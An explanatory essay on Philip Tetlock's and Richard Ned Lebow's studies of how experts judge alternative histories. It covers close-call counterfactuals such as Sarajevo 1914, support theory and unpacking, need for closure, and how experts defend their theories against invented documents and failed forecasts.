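# How ideology and added detail shape experts' judgments of what might have happened

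## How judgments about alternative histories are made and measured

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different. Historians and political scientists rely on such claims constantly, mostly without stating them. Between 1998 and 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a series of studies, some with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, to learn which alternative histories experts take seriously and whether the probabilities they give are consistent with one another.

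The murder at Sarajevo shows what a judgment about an alternative history involves. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Earlier that morning another conspirator had thrown a bomb at the archduke's car but failed to kill him. Princip got his chance because the driver took a wrong turn and stopped near him. Within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were at war. Many people would say that if the driver had kept to the right road and the assassination had failed, there would have been no war in 1914.

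The changed event in that sentence, the failed assassination, is the antecedent. The result that supposedly follows, no war in 1914, is the consequent. The connecting principle is the causal assumption that links the two, and people often leave it unstated. Here it might be that Austria-Hungary's leaders needed a pretext to attack Serbia and only the murder gave them one, or that Franz Ferdinand had argued against war with Serbia and would have kept doing so had he lived. Two historians can agree on the antecedent and the consequent while relying on different principles. The Sarajevo claim is also a close-call counterfactual, a claim that a small change (here, one turn of a steering wheel) would have led to a very different history.

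Anyone who says that the assassination caused the war has taken a position on this counterfactual. If the same war would have come at the same time without the murder, the murder was at most its occasion. A cause can sometimes be real even though its absence would have changed nothing, as when a second assassin is waiting around the corner. Philosophers have written a great deal about this, but such cases have little effect on how historians ordinarily use "because".

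Some historians still prefer to avoid counterfactuals. In a class on forecasting that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock contrasted E. H. Carr, who regarded them as a parlor game and a sore loser's version of history, with the economic historian Robert Fogel. Fogel argued that any causal inference from a historical sequence requires an assumption about what would have happened had the supposed cause been different. Carr wanted historians to study what did happen and work out why it had to happen, which Tetlock called "almost a prescription for hindsight bias". Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as having been more predictable than it was. Lebow (2009) gives another reason to use counterfactuals, which is that working through one exposes assumptions about politics that scholars hold so deeply they no longer notice them.

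Fogel was right about the logic, but Carr's suspicion is partly justified because nobody can rerun 1914. Archives can show how close the assassination came to failing, and scholars can check whether the connecting principle tends to hold in other crises, though the comparable ones are few and differ in many ways. Nobody can observe the consequent itself. Tetlock therefore could not mark experts right or wrong about what would have happened, but he could check whether their judgments followed the theories they already held and whether their probabilities added up.

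### Covering laws and three ways to resist a close call

Scholars of history and international relations often explain particular events by covering laws, which are general causal rules such as "states combine against any state that grows too strong". For 1914, the law might be that rival alliances in an arms race sooner or later go to war. A historian who believes this will think that if the assassination at Sarajevo had not started the war, something else would have. They will not welcome the suggestion that the war was a close call, because if a driver's mistake decided whether Europe went to war, the law explains less than they thought. One exception does not refute a rule about what usually happens, but a scholar who grants many close calls is left with a rule that explains little.

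Such a scholar can resist in three places. In their surveys for *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked experts a question about each, to be answered on a nine-point scale.

One can deny that the antecedent could have changed. Princip was one of several armed conspirators along the route, security was poor, and Franz Ferdinand had insisted on coming. On this view, someone was going to kill him that day, and the wrong turn only determined who. The matching survey question is only about how easily the antecedent could have gone differently.

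An expert can grant the antecedent but reject the connecting principle, denying that the consequent follows. For example, an expert might argue that even if the archduke had lived, Germany's generals would still have feared Russian rearmament and wanted war sooner rather than later, so it would have come in the summer of 1914 on some other pretext. The survey question asks for a conditional judgment of how likely the consequent would have been if the antecedent had occurred.

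One can also accept both the antecedent and the consequent but argue that they would have made little difference in the end. On this view, without a war in 1914, the alliances and arms would have remained, another Balkan crisis would have come in 1915 or 1916, and Europe would have fought much the same war. This is a second-order counterfactual, a claim that history, once diverted, would soon have returned to its actual course. In the survey, experts suppose that the antecedent and consequent have happened and judge how far history would then have stayed on its new path.

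Any of these replies could be true of Sarajevo, and a historian who has spent decades on the July crisis may have excellent grounds for one of them. The worry is that the grounds may come only from a general theory of war. Such a theory has little bearing on whether a bomb could have hit its target, which depends largely on evidence from police files and eyewitnesses. But some general theory is needed to judge whether war would have come anyway. If the covering law is the only reason to reject the close call, the rejection cannot also count as support for the law. One expert's answers are not enough to tell whether this has happened, but a pattern across many experts might be, so the surveys also measured what theories the experts held and how they preferred to think. Tetlock and Lebow report that both were related to the rejection of close calls.

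The main measure of how experts think was need for closure, a preference for firm, simple answers over open questions. Tetlock drew on items from a questionnaire that the psychologists Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski had published in 1994. In one item, people rate how much they agree that they dislike questions with many possible answers. Agreeing with another item, that they are always eager to consider a different opinion even after making up their minds, lowers their score.

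Tetlock's better-known labels, hedgehogs and foxes, come from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus. Hedgehogs are experts who reason from one big theory, while foxes draw on many partial theories and do not mind if these fit together badly. Most people fall somewhere between the two. The labels describe how someone reasons, not what they believe, so a Marxist and a free-market economist can both be hedgehogs.

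### Extensionality and support theory

The other check is whether an expert's probabilities add up, which can be tested without taking a view about 1914. It relies on extensionality, the rule that two descriptions of the same set of events must get the same probability. If the Democratic candidate in an election is also the incumbent, then "the Democrat wins" and "the incumbent wins" describe the same outcome, and a person who knows this should judge them equally likely.

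Tetlock and Lebow applied the rule to historical crises by collecting two sets of estimates from experts. An inevitability curve shows how likely an expert thinks the actual outcome was on each date. An impossibility curve shows how likely the expert thinks all other outcomes combined were on the same dates. The two estimates for each date must sum to 100 percent, and the second should stay the same whether the expert judges the other outcomes together or one at a time.

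People often break this rule, and the leading account of how they do so is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). On most theories of subjective probability, a person attaches a probability to an event. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler attached it to a description of an event, which they called a hypothesis. Each hypothesis A has a degree of support, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence for A that the judge has in mind. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

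P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support can come from hard data, such as the homicide rate in a population, or from an impression. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example of judging that Jim studies engineering because he resembles the stereotype of an engineering student.

What happens when somebody replaces a broad possibility with a list of the more specific possibilities it contains? Psychologists call this unpacking. "Homicide" becomes "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", and the set of deaths is exactly the same. Suppose A1 and A2 are exclusive and together make up A. Support theory then has two inequalities:

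s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

The left-hand inequality means that listing the parts tends to raise support, or at least does not lower it. The list may remind the judge of an overlooked possibility or give more weight to one already in mind. The right-hand inequality means that support tends to rise again when the judge evaluates each part separately. In the 1994 version, the right-hand relation was an equality. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed it in 1997, in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, to allow for a difference between judging a list as a whole and judging its items one by one.

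Suppose the assassination has failed. Let A be "a general European war breaks out by 1916 anyway" and B be "no such war". A can be split into A1, a war that starts in the Balkans, and A2, a war that starts anywhere else. In this invented example, an expert's support is 4 for A, 5 for the explicit list "A1 or A2", 3 for A1 alone, 3 for A2 alone and 6 for B.

When asked to judge war against no war, the expert answers 4 / (4 + 6), or 40 percent. If the question lists the two kinds of war, the answer rises to 5 / (5 + 6), about 45 percent. If each kind instead gets its own question, the expert judges A1 against "anything other than a war that starts in the Balkans", which combines A2 and B. The separate supports for A2 and B add up to 9, but their support when combined may be lower, say 7. The answer for A1 is then 3 / (3 + 7), or 30 percent. The answer for A2 is also 30 percent, so the total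 for war is 60 percent.

So the expert has given the same event 40, 45 and 60 percent, without learning anything new about Europe. The last result is an example of subadditivity, which means judging a class of outcomes less likely than the sum of the judgments given to its parts. It also makes the expert's probabilities of 30 percent for A1, 30 for A2 and 60 for B sum to 120. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain why this must be an error. The hypotheses are mutually exclusive, so no two can be true together, and exhaustive, so one of them must be true. Their probabilities must therefore sum to exactly 100 percent. This wouldn't apply to hypotheses that aren't mutually exclusive. "War starts in the Balkans" and "Russia mobilizes first" could each deserve 60 percent, because both could happen.

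Under the formula, when an expert judges only two hypotheses against each other and their descriptions stay the same, the answers always sum to 100 percent because each is a share of the same total. In the example, the expert gives war 40 percent and peace 60 percent. An expert's inevitability and impossibility estimates could therefore match perfectly even if the impossibility estimate were still sensitive to unpacking. The inconsistency appears only when someone divides the broad hypothesis into more specific possibilities.

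How much support the lump loses may depend on what it is up against. Koehler and colleagues write the support for "not A" as a weight w, between 0 and 1, times the summed support of everything that "not A" contains. In the example w is 7/9 when the expert judges either kind of war. They then suggest that the weight falls as the evidence for A grows:

w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is greater than 0

On this model, people who have a strong candidate in front of them do not carefully consider the alternatives, so evidence can raise the judged probability of every answer at once. Suppose a student must be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and we learn that the student likes to keep up with current events. Each major now seems more plausible, and people judge all four more probable, even though only one can be true and a gain for one should mean a loss for the others.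 The same could happen to someone who reads a persuasive case for each of several alternative histories.

Support theory describes how people judge, not how they should, and the inequalities alone don't show which of the expert's three figures for war is nearest the truth. The 40 percent may be too low because the expert forgot wars that start outside the Balkans. The 60 percent may be too high because each question drew attention to one kind of war and away from peace. Coherence requires only that the figures agree, so the expert can restore it by raising the figure for the whole or cutting those for the parts.

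### Three things people mean by "adding detail"

Unpacking is often described as adding detail, and so are two other operations that probability theory treats differently.

When a class of outcomes is divided, its parts are joined by "or". For example, a war that begins by 1916 starts in the Balkans or elsewhere. If the parts don't overlap and together cover the whole class, then P(A) = P(A1) + P(A2). The total should stay the same however finely the class is divided, and no part can be more likely than the whole. Judges who realize while dividing the class that they had overlooked a possibility may revise the total, but they should then give the same new figure for the class whether or not it is divided.

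Adding events to a single story joins them with "and": the assassination fails, and there is no war in 1914, and Franz Ferdinand succeeds to the throne and gives the empire's Slavs a larger share of power. Each added event lowers the probability of the story or, if the event was certain given the rest, leaves it unchanged: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Someone who judges a story with several events more likely than one of those events alone commits the conjunction fallacy. The error is tempting because the added events often supply reasons to believe the outcome. "Franz Ferdinand lives, restrains the generals, and there is no war in 1914" may sound more plausible than "no war in 1914". Peace may well be likelier *given* that the archduke restrains the generals, but the full story cannot be more likely than peace by any route.

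Multiplying along a chain of steps is a way of putting a number on a story of that second sort. The judge estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The three survey questions about a close call form a chain, with each depending on the one before. An expert might put the chance that the assassination fails at 60 percent, the chance of no war in 1914 given that failure at 50 percent, and the chance that peace then lasts until 1920 at 40 percent. The chance of a lasting change by this route is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 percent. The experts' actual ratings can't be multiplied this way because they are scores on nine-point scales, not probabilities. The combined probability falls quickly as steps are added, even when each step is likely. Ten steps at 90 percent each give about 35 percent.

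Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid, but people can use the wrong probabilities. Each one has to be conditional on the steps before it. If peace holds in 1914 because Franz Ferdinand is restraining the generals, he is probably still there to restrain them in 1915, so a judge who uses the general chance of peace in 1915 will get too low an answer. The product is also the probability of only one path, and an outcome usually has several. For example, Princip might have killed the archduke and Vienna might still have accepted Serbia's reply to its ultimatum. The probability of no world war is the sum of the probabilities of every separate path to it.

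The same rules apply to stories about the future. A detailed AI scenario describes, step by step and with dates, how AI development might unfold. It comes true exactly as written only if every event in it happens, so the full story can be no more likely than its least likely event. Its final outcome may be much more likely than the full story, since other sequences of events could also lead to it.

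## Experts reject alternative histories that threaten their theories

In the first study of *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock compared experts' theories with their reactions to close calls. Of the specialists he approached, 94 (37 percent) responded.

The specialists filled in four scales measuring their beliefs about what causes events in world politics. They also judged close-call counterfactuals that undid five historical outcomes. Tetlock then used regression to test how well the experts' beliefs and ways of thinking predicted their rejection of close calls. These factors explained between 34 and 48 percent of the variance in their answers.

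Tetlock and Lebow then ran three surveys, each about a different theory, with groups of 87 and 63 specialists. About 30 percent of the people they approached replied. One theory was the balance of power, which holds that attempts to dominate a continent fail because other states combine to stop them. Anyone who believes this has a reason to doubt, for example, that Germany would have won the First World War if its armies had taken Paris in 1914.

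Another survey was about nuclear deterrence, the theory that governments with nuclear weapons avoid war with one another because they fear retaliation. This theory fits badly with any claim that one officer's mistake during the Cold War could have led to a nuclear exchange. The remaining survey was about Western advantage, the idea that Europe's strengths made its domination of the world likely long before it happened. A close call that threatens this idea might begin with China's Ming emperors keeping the ocean-going fleets they gave up in the fifteenth century, and end with Chinese colonies in the Americas.

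R², the share of variance explained, was 0.47, 0.43 and 0.41. Knowing an expert's theory and need for closure would therefore have reduced the typical error in guessing that expert's answers by about a quarter. That is a strong relationship for a survey of opinions, but more than half the variance remains unexplained, so many experts must have given answers that didn't fit their theories.

The low response rates could have made these figures too high or too low. If experts with firm views were more likely to reply, the samples had too many people at the extremes, which tends to raise correlations. But historians who share Carr's contempt for counterfactuals may not have replied, and some of them would have been the strongest rejecters. Neither possibility eliminates the relationship, though both are reasons not to generalize the 47 percent figure to all historians.

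### Resistance to the consequent and to the antecedent

In these surveys, experts' theories correlated much more strongly with their views of what would have followed from a change (0.54 on average) than with their views of whether the change could have occurred (0.29). Squaring these correlations shows that theory explained about 29 percent of the variance in views of the consequences and 8 percent in views of whether the change was possible.

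This is roughly what one would expect if experts use their theories sensibly, since a general theory of war has little bearing on the driver's wrong turn at Sarajevo. If experts rejected every unwelcome story by any available means, they would have had no reason not to dispute the antecedent too. Denying that the driver could have gone straight on would protect the theory just as well as denying that peace would have followed.

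Some of the gap could come from random error, which weakens every correlation with the answers it affects, because experts may have been less sure what to make of questions about antecedents. Correlations shrink with the square root of a measure's reliability, the share of its variance that is not random error. If the answers about consequents had a reliability of 0.8, random error alone could account for the gap only if the answers about antecedents had a reliability of about 0.23, which would make them mostly noise. Experts may also have largely agreed about the antecedents, which would leave few differences for any theory to explain.

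Sampling error is a smaller worry. In a sample of 94, a single correlation of 0.54 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.67, and one of 0.29 would have an interval of about 0.09 to 0.47. These intervals overlap, but each figure is an average of several correlations and the same experts answered both kinds of question, so the comparison is probably more precise than the intervals suggest.

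However, Tetlock's 1998 paper and the paper by Tetlock and Lebow report the same two average correlations, 0.54 and 0.29. Even if two separate samples of about 90 people came from populations with identical true correlations, both figures would be unlikely to match to two decimal places. The chance would be about one in a thousand if each average varied as much as a single correlation does. Averages vary less, so the real chance would be higher, but still low. The papers may share some respondents, or the later paper may include a passage from the earlier one. Either way, it is safer to count the pattern as one finding than as a finding and its replication.

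If a theory has no bearing on whether an antecedent could have happened, believers and doubters should on average give the same answer, and the correlation should be near zero rather than 0.29. Some antecedents, though, are what a theory is about. A believer in the balance of power has a respectable reason to deny that Britain could have stayed neutral in 1914, since the theory would lead one to expect Britain to join the weaker side against a rising Germany. The same believer has no such reason to deny that a bomb could have bounced differently. A correlation between belief in the theory and views about the bomb would be much better evidence of bias than one between belief in the theory and views about British policy. The 0.29 is an average over all the antecedents, so it doesn't show how much comes from each kind.

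### How need for closure strengthens the link

Experts with a strong theory rejected more of the close calls that threatened it, and the link between theory and rejection was stronger among those with a high need for closure. Statisticians call this an interaction. In a regression it takes the form of a product:

rejection = b0 + b1 × theory + b2 × closure + b3 × (theory × closure)

The effect of believing the theory more strongly is then b1 + b3 × closure, so it depends on the expert's need for closure. Suppose, as an invented example, that b1 is 0.50 and b3 is 0.15, with theory and closure measured in standard deviations from the average. For an expert with average need for closure, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief in the theory raises rejection by 0.50. For an expert one standard deviation above average in need for closure, it raises rejection by 0.65. For an expert one standard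 deviation below average, who is more comfortable with open questions, it still raises rejection, but only by 0.35.

The usual test of b3 divides the estimate by its standard error to give a t value. In Tetlock and Lebow's regression table, the t values for the interactions run from 2.06 to 2.10. With samples of 87 and 63, these correspond to p values of about 0.04, meaning that if there were no interaction, a result at least this large would turn up about one time in 25. Some are nevertheless marked as significant at a stricter level than 0.05. The 0.01 level requires a t value of about 2.65. A one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, would halve the p values to about 0.02, which is still above 0.01. The marks are most likely a mistake, and the t values are the better guide.

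These results point to a real effect but support it rather weakly. If the regressions contained only the three predictors in the formula, the interaction would add three or four percentage points to the variance explained, which totals more than 40%. It is also a little unusual for several tests of a sizeable effect to all give p-values so close to 0.05. An earlier finding supports the effect, since Tetlock also found in 1998 that the experts who most wanted closure were the readiest to reject close calls that undermined their theories.

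It is also unclear what the interaction means. The most natural reading is that people who dislike open questions protect the explanation they already have. Another is that people who want firm answers apply a theory more consistently, while colleagues with the same theory make exceptions or bring in other ideas. People who like definite answers may also prefer the ends of a nine-point scale to its middle. The same difference in belief would then produce a bigger difference in their ratings, even if they defended their theories no harder than anyone else.

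### When consistency looks like bias

Tetlock concedes that an expert who rejects a close call because of a theory may only be taking the theory seriously. He ends the 1998 paper by noting that some people might see a willingness to entertain close calls as openness, and others as a failure to stick to a well-supported explanation.

A short calculation shows how much correlation can arise without bias. Let L be the claim that the balance of power works as a general law, A that German armies take Paris in 1914, and C that Germany goes on to dominate Europe. If the fall of Paris tells us nothing about L, then

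P(C given A) = P(C given A and L) × P(L) + P(C given A and not L) × (1 − P(L))

Suppose two historians agree that German domination would have a 10 percent chance if the law holds and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't, but one is 90 percent sure of the law and the other only 20 percent sure. The first should put the chance of German domination at 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 15 percent. The second should put it at 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80, or 50 percent. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, whereas a historian whose answer did not depend on the law would need to explain why. A survey of many such historians would find a strong correlation between belief in the law and the rejection of close calls.

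So the correlation of 0.54 can't by itself show that experts are closed-minded. It would be evidence of bias if their confidence in the law were unreasonable to begin with, but the surveys did not test that. Experts' judgments of particular cases may also have shaped their theories, which is the reverse of what "theory-driven" suggests. A historian might spend years studying Cold War crises, conclude that none of them was close to war, and come to believe in deterrence for that reason. The historian's views of the crises would then match the theory because they led to it.

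The choice of questions makes the problem worse, because some of the items that measured belief nearly restate the outcomes they were supposed to predict. For example, experts rated the statement that the superpowers "never really came close to nuclear war". Anyone who agrees with this has already rejected nearly every close-call scenario in which the Cold War turns nuclear, so their rejection of a particular one shows very little about how theories affect judgment.

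Even one such item can inflate a scale's correlation with rejection. If a belief scale had three general statements, each correlating 0.3 with rejection and 0.4 with each of the others, their average would correlate about 0.39 with rejection. Adding a fourth statement that correlates 0.4 with the other three but 0.8 with rejection, because it is almost the same question, would raise the scale's correlation to about 0.57 and more than double the variance explained, from 15 to 33 percent. These figures are made up, and the real scales may have been inflated much less. Still, the overlap is a reason to think that the published percentages overestimate how far a general theory shapes judgments about particular events. It might also account for part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.29, since a statement about how close war came has more in common with a question about consequents than with one about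 antecedents.

A better survey would measure faith in deterrence without mentioning the historical cases. It could ask experts to rate statements about why states avoid war in general, some months before asking them about a particular crisis. It could also include changes to history that no theory of world politics addresses, such as different weather or a change in a leader's health. If believers in deterrence still found those changes harder to imagine than doubters did, consistency with their beliefs would be a weak explanation for the difference.

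A more direct way to separate bias from consistency is to test whether experts apply different standards to evidence depending on which side it favours. The correlational surveys did not include such a test. In separate experiments, Tetlock and Lebow found that the link between experts' theories and their rejection of alternative histories weakened when they had to unpack the alternatives, which suggests the resistance may not be fixed.

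The overlap problem is worse in later research on military officers. In *Challenges to Creative Thinking*, Zwald, Berejikian and colleagues gave 479 active-duty US officers short descriptions of an invented crisis. A rival had mobilized forces near an American ally, and intelligence analysts did not know whether it meant to seize territory or only to send a political signal. The officers chose between standing firm with a stronger military posture and launching a limited strike, then explained why in writing. Coders sorted their reasons into realpolitik (military costs, risks and effectiveness), classic liberalism (international rules, allies and legitimacy) and moral reasoning.

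Of the officers who recommended a strike, 89 percent gave realpolitik reasons and 10 percent gave classic liberal ones, compared with 55 and 32 percent of those who recommended standing firm. The chi-square of 25.2 in 450 usable answers implies an association between reasons and choice of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would very rarely produce this association, but it is modest, and it is based on officers' explanations for choices they had just made. Someone who has recommended bombing the rival's new equipment is likely to write about military effectiveness, whatever theory of world politics they hold. Tetlock at least measured theories and reactions with separate questions.

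Zwald and colleagues also conclude that officers lack flexibility, since their mix of reasons was much the same whether the crisis was conventional, nuclear or in cyberspace. But each officer read about only one kind of crisis, so the data can't show whether any of them would have reasoned differently about another. The researchers also gave all three versions the same underlying facts, so a good reason to think about military risk in one may be a good reason in the others. The study is evidence that professionals facing the same uncertain facts reason from different starting points, and that those starting points correlate with their recommendations, but it has little bearing on how experts judge the past.

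### Caplan's objection about the choice of questions

The economist Bryan Caplan has a different complaint, which he first made about Tetlock's forecasting research. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that experts predicted political events little better than random guessing. Caplan's *Tackling Tetlock* attributes much of this result to the choice of questions. Tetlock did not want to annoy specialists with questions that were too obvious, so he left out those on which they had a solid consensus. In Caplan's view, the results show that experts are overconfident about controversial matters but do not cast doubt on their core findings.

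Caplan also argued in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were too easy for the chimp, as well as too hard for the experts, because Tetlock had sorted the possible answers into sensible categories beforehand. The chimp, guessing at random, therefore couldn't pick the absurd answers that experts would have ruled out themselves. Caplan noted that in the one major comparison with laypeople, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts and also worse than the chimp.

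*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper on the same forecasts, partly agrees. It says that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did. It also considers easier questions, about things that rarely change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons.

In *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, Caplan extends the argument to the past, claiming that many counterfactuals are fairly easy to answer. If nobody had assassinated Julius Caesar in 44 BC, he would very probably have stayed in power for another five or ten years, and the civil war that followed his death would not have happened. If Lenin had died early in 1917, his followers would not have overthrown Kerensky's government. Caplan's method is to undo an event that was both rare and powerful, extend existing trends, and stop after a decade or two. Caplan claims no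 idea what would have become of the Roman Empire in the long run.

This is a persuasive limit on how far the surveys generalize. If Tetlock had asked whether Caesar would have been alive in April had he survived March, almost everybody would have said yes, and theory could not have predicted differences in their answers because there would have been almost none. Asking about contested counterfactuals raises the correlation between answers and theory, particularly if experts disagree *because* their theories conflict. The figure of 34 to 48 percent therefore applies to questions that divide scholars, and it would surely be much smaller across all the claims historians might make about what would have happened.

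The objection matters less for what the surveys were designed to measure. Caplan was mainly disputing the claim that experts are inaccurate or overconfident, and nobody scored these experts for accuracy. The surveys also didn't compare them with laypeople, so the results don't support the idea that an amateur would judge 1914 better. To find out whether experts' theories predict their rejection of close calls, a researcher has to ask about cases where people disagree. Choosing such cases also can't explain why experts' theories predicted their judgments of consequents so much better than their judgments of antecedents.

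People can also disagree about which counterfactuals are easy. Caplan thinks that if Princip hadn't killed the archduke, Europe would very likely have stayed at peace for at least a few more years, because incidents shocking enough to start a major war very rarely occur. Many historians of 1914 would dispute that, because they consider a different trend relevant. The great powers had gone through serious crises over Bosnia in 1908 and 1909, Morocco in 1911 and the Balkans in 1912 and 1913. Including the summer of 1914, there were four crises in about six years, one of which led to general war.

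Suppose crises had kept coming every two years, each with a one-in-four chance of war. The chance of avoiding war for the next four years would have been 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. Four cases are a thin basis for this estimate, and Caplan could fairly reply that the powers had settled three of the crises without fighting one another. But anyone extending the trend has to decide whether to extrapolate from how rare great wars are or from how often the powers came near one. A theory of what causes wars will affect that decision, so a simple extension of trends may rely on the same connecting principle that the experts were arguing about.

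### How far "ideology" is the right word

Most of what these surveys measured was narrower than ideology in the ordinary sense, which is roughly left against right. Belief in the balance of power is a theory about how states behave, and it doesn't commit a scholar to any view on taxes or the welfare state. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school that made the balance of power central to the study of international relations, was a prominent critic of the Vietnam War. Scholars who trust nuclear deterrence can likewise vote for any party.

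Experts' political attitudes and theories sometimes go together. Tetlock labeled one component of the experts' views "anticommunist realpolitik." A component is a summary score built from answers that tend to rise and fall together, and this one combines a political attitude, hostility to communism, with a theory, that power and interest govern relations between states. The combined score can't show whether the attitude or the theory leads such an expert to reject a close call. The theory might give the expert a reason to think that events would have turned out much as they did, or the alternative might be unwelcome because it makes communism look better or American policy look worse.

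The distinction between theoretical commitment and ideology matters when judging whether experts are biased. A scholar who rejects a close call because a general theory makes it improbable may be reasoning in the way the calculation about Paris allows, but someone who rejects it because it makes the wrong side look good can't defend the judgment that way. "Theoretical commitment" better describes experts' views on the balance of power, nuclear deterrence and Western advantage, although the idea of Western advantage has obvious political overtones. "Ideology" better describes their views of Soviet history where these divide along left-right lines. On that subject, Tetlock could also test how experts treated new evidence from the archives.

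## How experts defend a theory against new documents and failed forecasts

A researcher can test whether experts' theories shape their judgments or only grew out of them by changing the evidence and seeing whether the judgments change too. Tetlock tried this in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999). The article reports twelve studies and also appeared as a book chapter in 2002.

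The first two studies compared experts' political outlook with their beliefs about alternative histories. Tetlock wanted to know how far those beliefs were theory-driven (predictable from an expert's abstract preconceptions) and how far they were data-driven (constrained by the particular facts of each episode).

It is easiest to tell whether specialists judge cases on their facts or from a general view of communism when the cases have little in common. Two such cases are whether the Soviet Communist Party could have avoided Stalin in the 1920s and whether the Cold War would have ended sooner if American presidents of the 1980s had been more conciliatory. The decades, people and documents are all different, so if specialists judged each case on its facts, their answers to one would be a poor guide to their answers to the other. But if both answers come from a general view of communism, someone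 who knew only a specialist's politics could guess them fairly well.

Tetlock concluded that experts generally leaned toward theory-driven reasoning, especially those who strongly preferred simple, final explanations. This finding agrees with the surveys on covering laws but, like them, it can't show whether the outlook or the judgments came first.

### Judging an invented document

In the next three studies, experts judged archive discoveries that Tetlock had made up. Some supported the experts' beliefs about alternative histories and others undercut them.

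Suppose two historians both believe that Germany's generals would have got the war they wanted in the summer of 1914 even without the assassination in Sarajevo. A researcher tells the first that scholars have found a general staff memorandum from May 1914 in which the generals agree to put off any war until 1917, and explains how the scholars authenticated it. The second historian reads the same account, except that the generals agree to fight before the autumn. Both then rate how convincing the find is.

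The memorandum is invented, so it can't have contributed to either historian's original theory. This rules out the reverse explanation, which was a problem for the surveys. The two versions differ only in what the generals decided, so if historians who share a theory consistently rate the second find as better scholarship, the reason must be its conclusion.

Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* discusses a similar trick that the Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane played on a group of cardiologists. Cochrane was running a trial that compared treatment in hospital cardiac units with recovery at home. The early results slightly favored home, but he showed the cardiologists the figures with the two groups swapped. They told him it would be unethical to continue the trial, because patients at home were doing worse. Slate Star Codex suggests that if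 they had seen the true figures first, they would have called the experiment flawed and the small difference a coincidence, which would mean they chose their standards of evidence to fit the conclusion they wanted.

The 2002 version of *Theory-Driven Reasoning* reports that the experts generally tended toward belief perseverance, or holding on to a belief after the evidence has turned against it. This tendency was again stronger among experts who preferred simple and final explanations.

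However, experts who are more skeptical of unwelcome documents aren't necessarily biased. Slate Star Codex gives the example of sonar scans of Loch Ness. It is reasonable to accept a scan that finds no monster and to suspect a fault in one that finds a monster, even if the same crew made both with the same equipment.

The historians of 1914 can use the same argument, and some arithmetic shows how far it goes. Say that one of them is 90 percent sure the generals wanted war that summer, and thinks that 80 percent of finds like this one are sound. A sound find points to the truth, while an unsound one is equally likely to point either way. There are two ways that a memorandum in favor of delay could turn up:

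- The find is sound and the historian is wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- The find is unsound and happens to point toward delay: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

The historian should now put the probability that the find is sound at 0.08 / 0.18, or 44 percent. If the memorandum had favored war, the probability would be 0.72 / 0.82, or 88 percent. An unbiased historian should therefore think the welcome document about twice as likely to be sound as the unwelcome one, although the scholars authenticated both in the same way.

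But the historian's confidence in the belief about the generals should also fall, from 90 percent to 50, because in half of the cases where such a memorandum turns up, the generals did want to wait. A second, independent document supporting the same conclusion should lower it to 10 percent. It is a mistake to doubt the document and stay at 90 percent, or to return to 90 percent before judging the next one, because a historian could then dismiss any number of documents one at a time.

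Experts' ratings of a document are therefore weak evidence of bias on their own. A better test would measure their beliefs before and after they read it, and compare the change with what they had said about the reliability of such finds. It would also help to ask about method separately, because a surprising result is some reason to suspect a mistake but no reason to change one's mind about which tests of paper and ink are adequate. With real archives, experts could commit to predictions before anyone opens the files, as in the "retrodiction tournaments" that *Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends for claims about history.

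### Forecasts that failed

New documents rarely settle an argument about what would have happened, but a forecast can clearly fail. The second study in Tetlock's 1998 paper used specialists' forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. After the outcomes were known, Tetlock asked the specialists, among other things, how far they agreed that a different outcome had almost happened. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement.

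| Subject of the forecast | Specialists | Average among those who were wrong | Average among those who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 38 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| South Africa | 26 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 29 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

Experts who had been wrong about the Soviet Union or South Africa were much more inclined to say that they had almost been right. Someone who had expected the Communist Party to keep its hold on the Soviet Union, for example, could point to August 1991, when hard-liners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow but gave up within three days. An expert who had predicted that white minority rule would last in South Africa could cite P. W. Botha's stroke in 1989, which helped bring F. W. de Klerk to power.

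The difference on Canada was small and statistically unreliable, mostly because the experts who were right averaged more than two points higher than in the other two cases. Their average was probably higher because Quebec's voters rejected independence in October 1995 by only 50.6 percent to 49.4, so experts who had expected Canada to hold together could hardly deny that secession had been close. The two groups had much more room to disagree about the Soviet Union and South Africa, where no vote count showed how close the other outcome had come.

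The Canadian result is also imprecise, though, because it comes from only 29 specialists. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of two points and half the specialists were wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.7 to 2.3. So the Canadian specialists may have used the same defense to a lesser extent.

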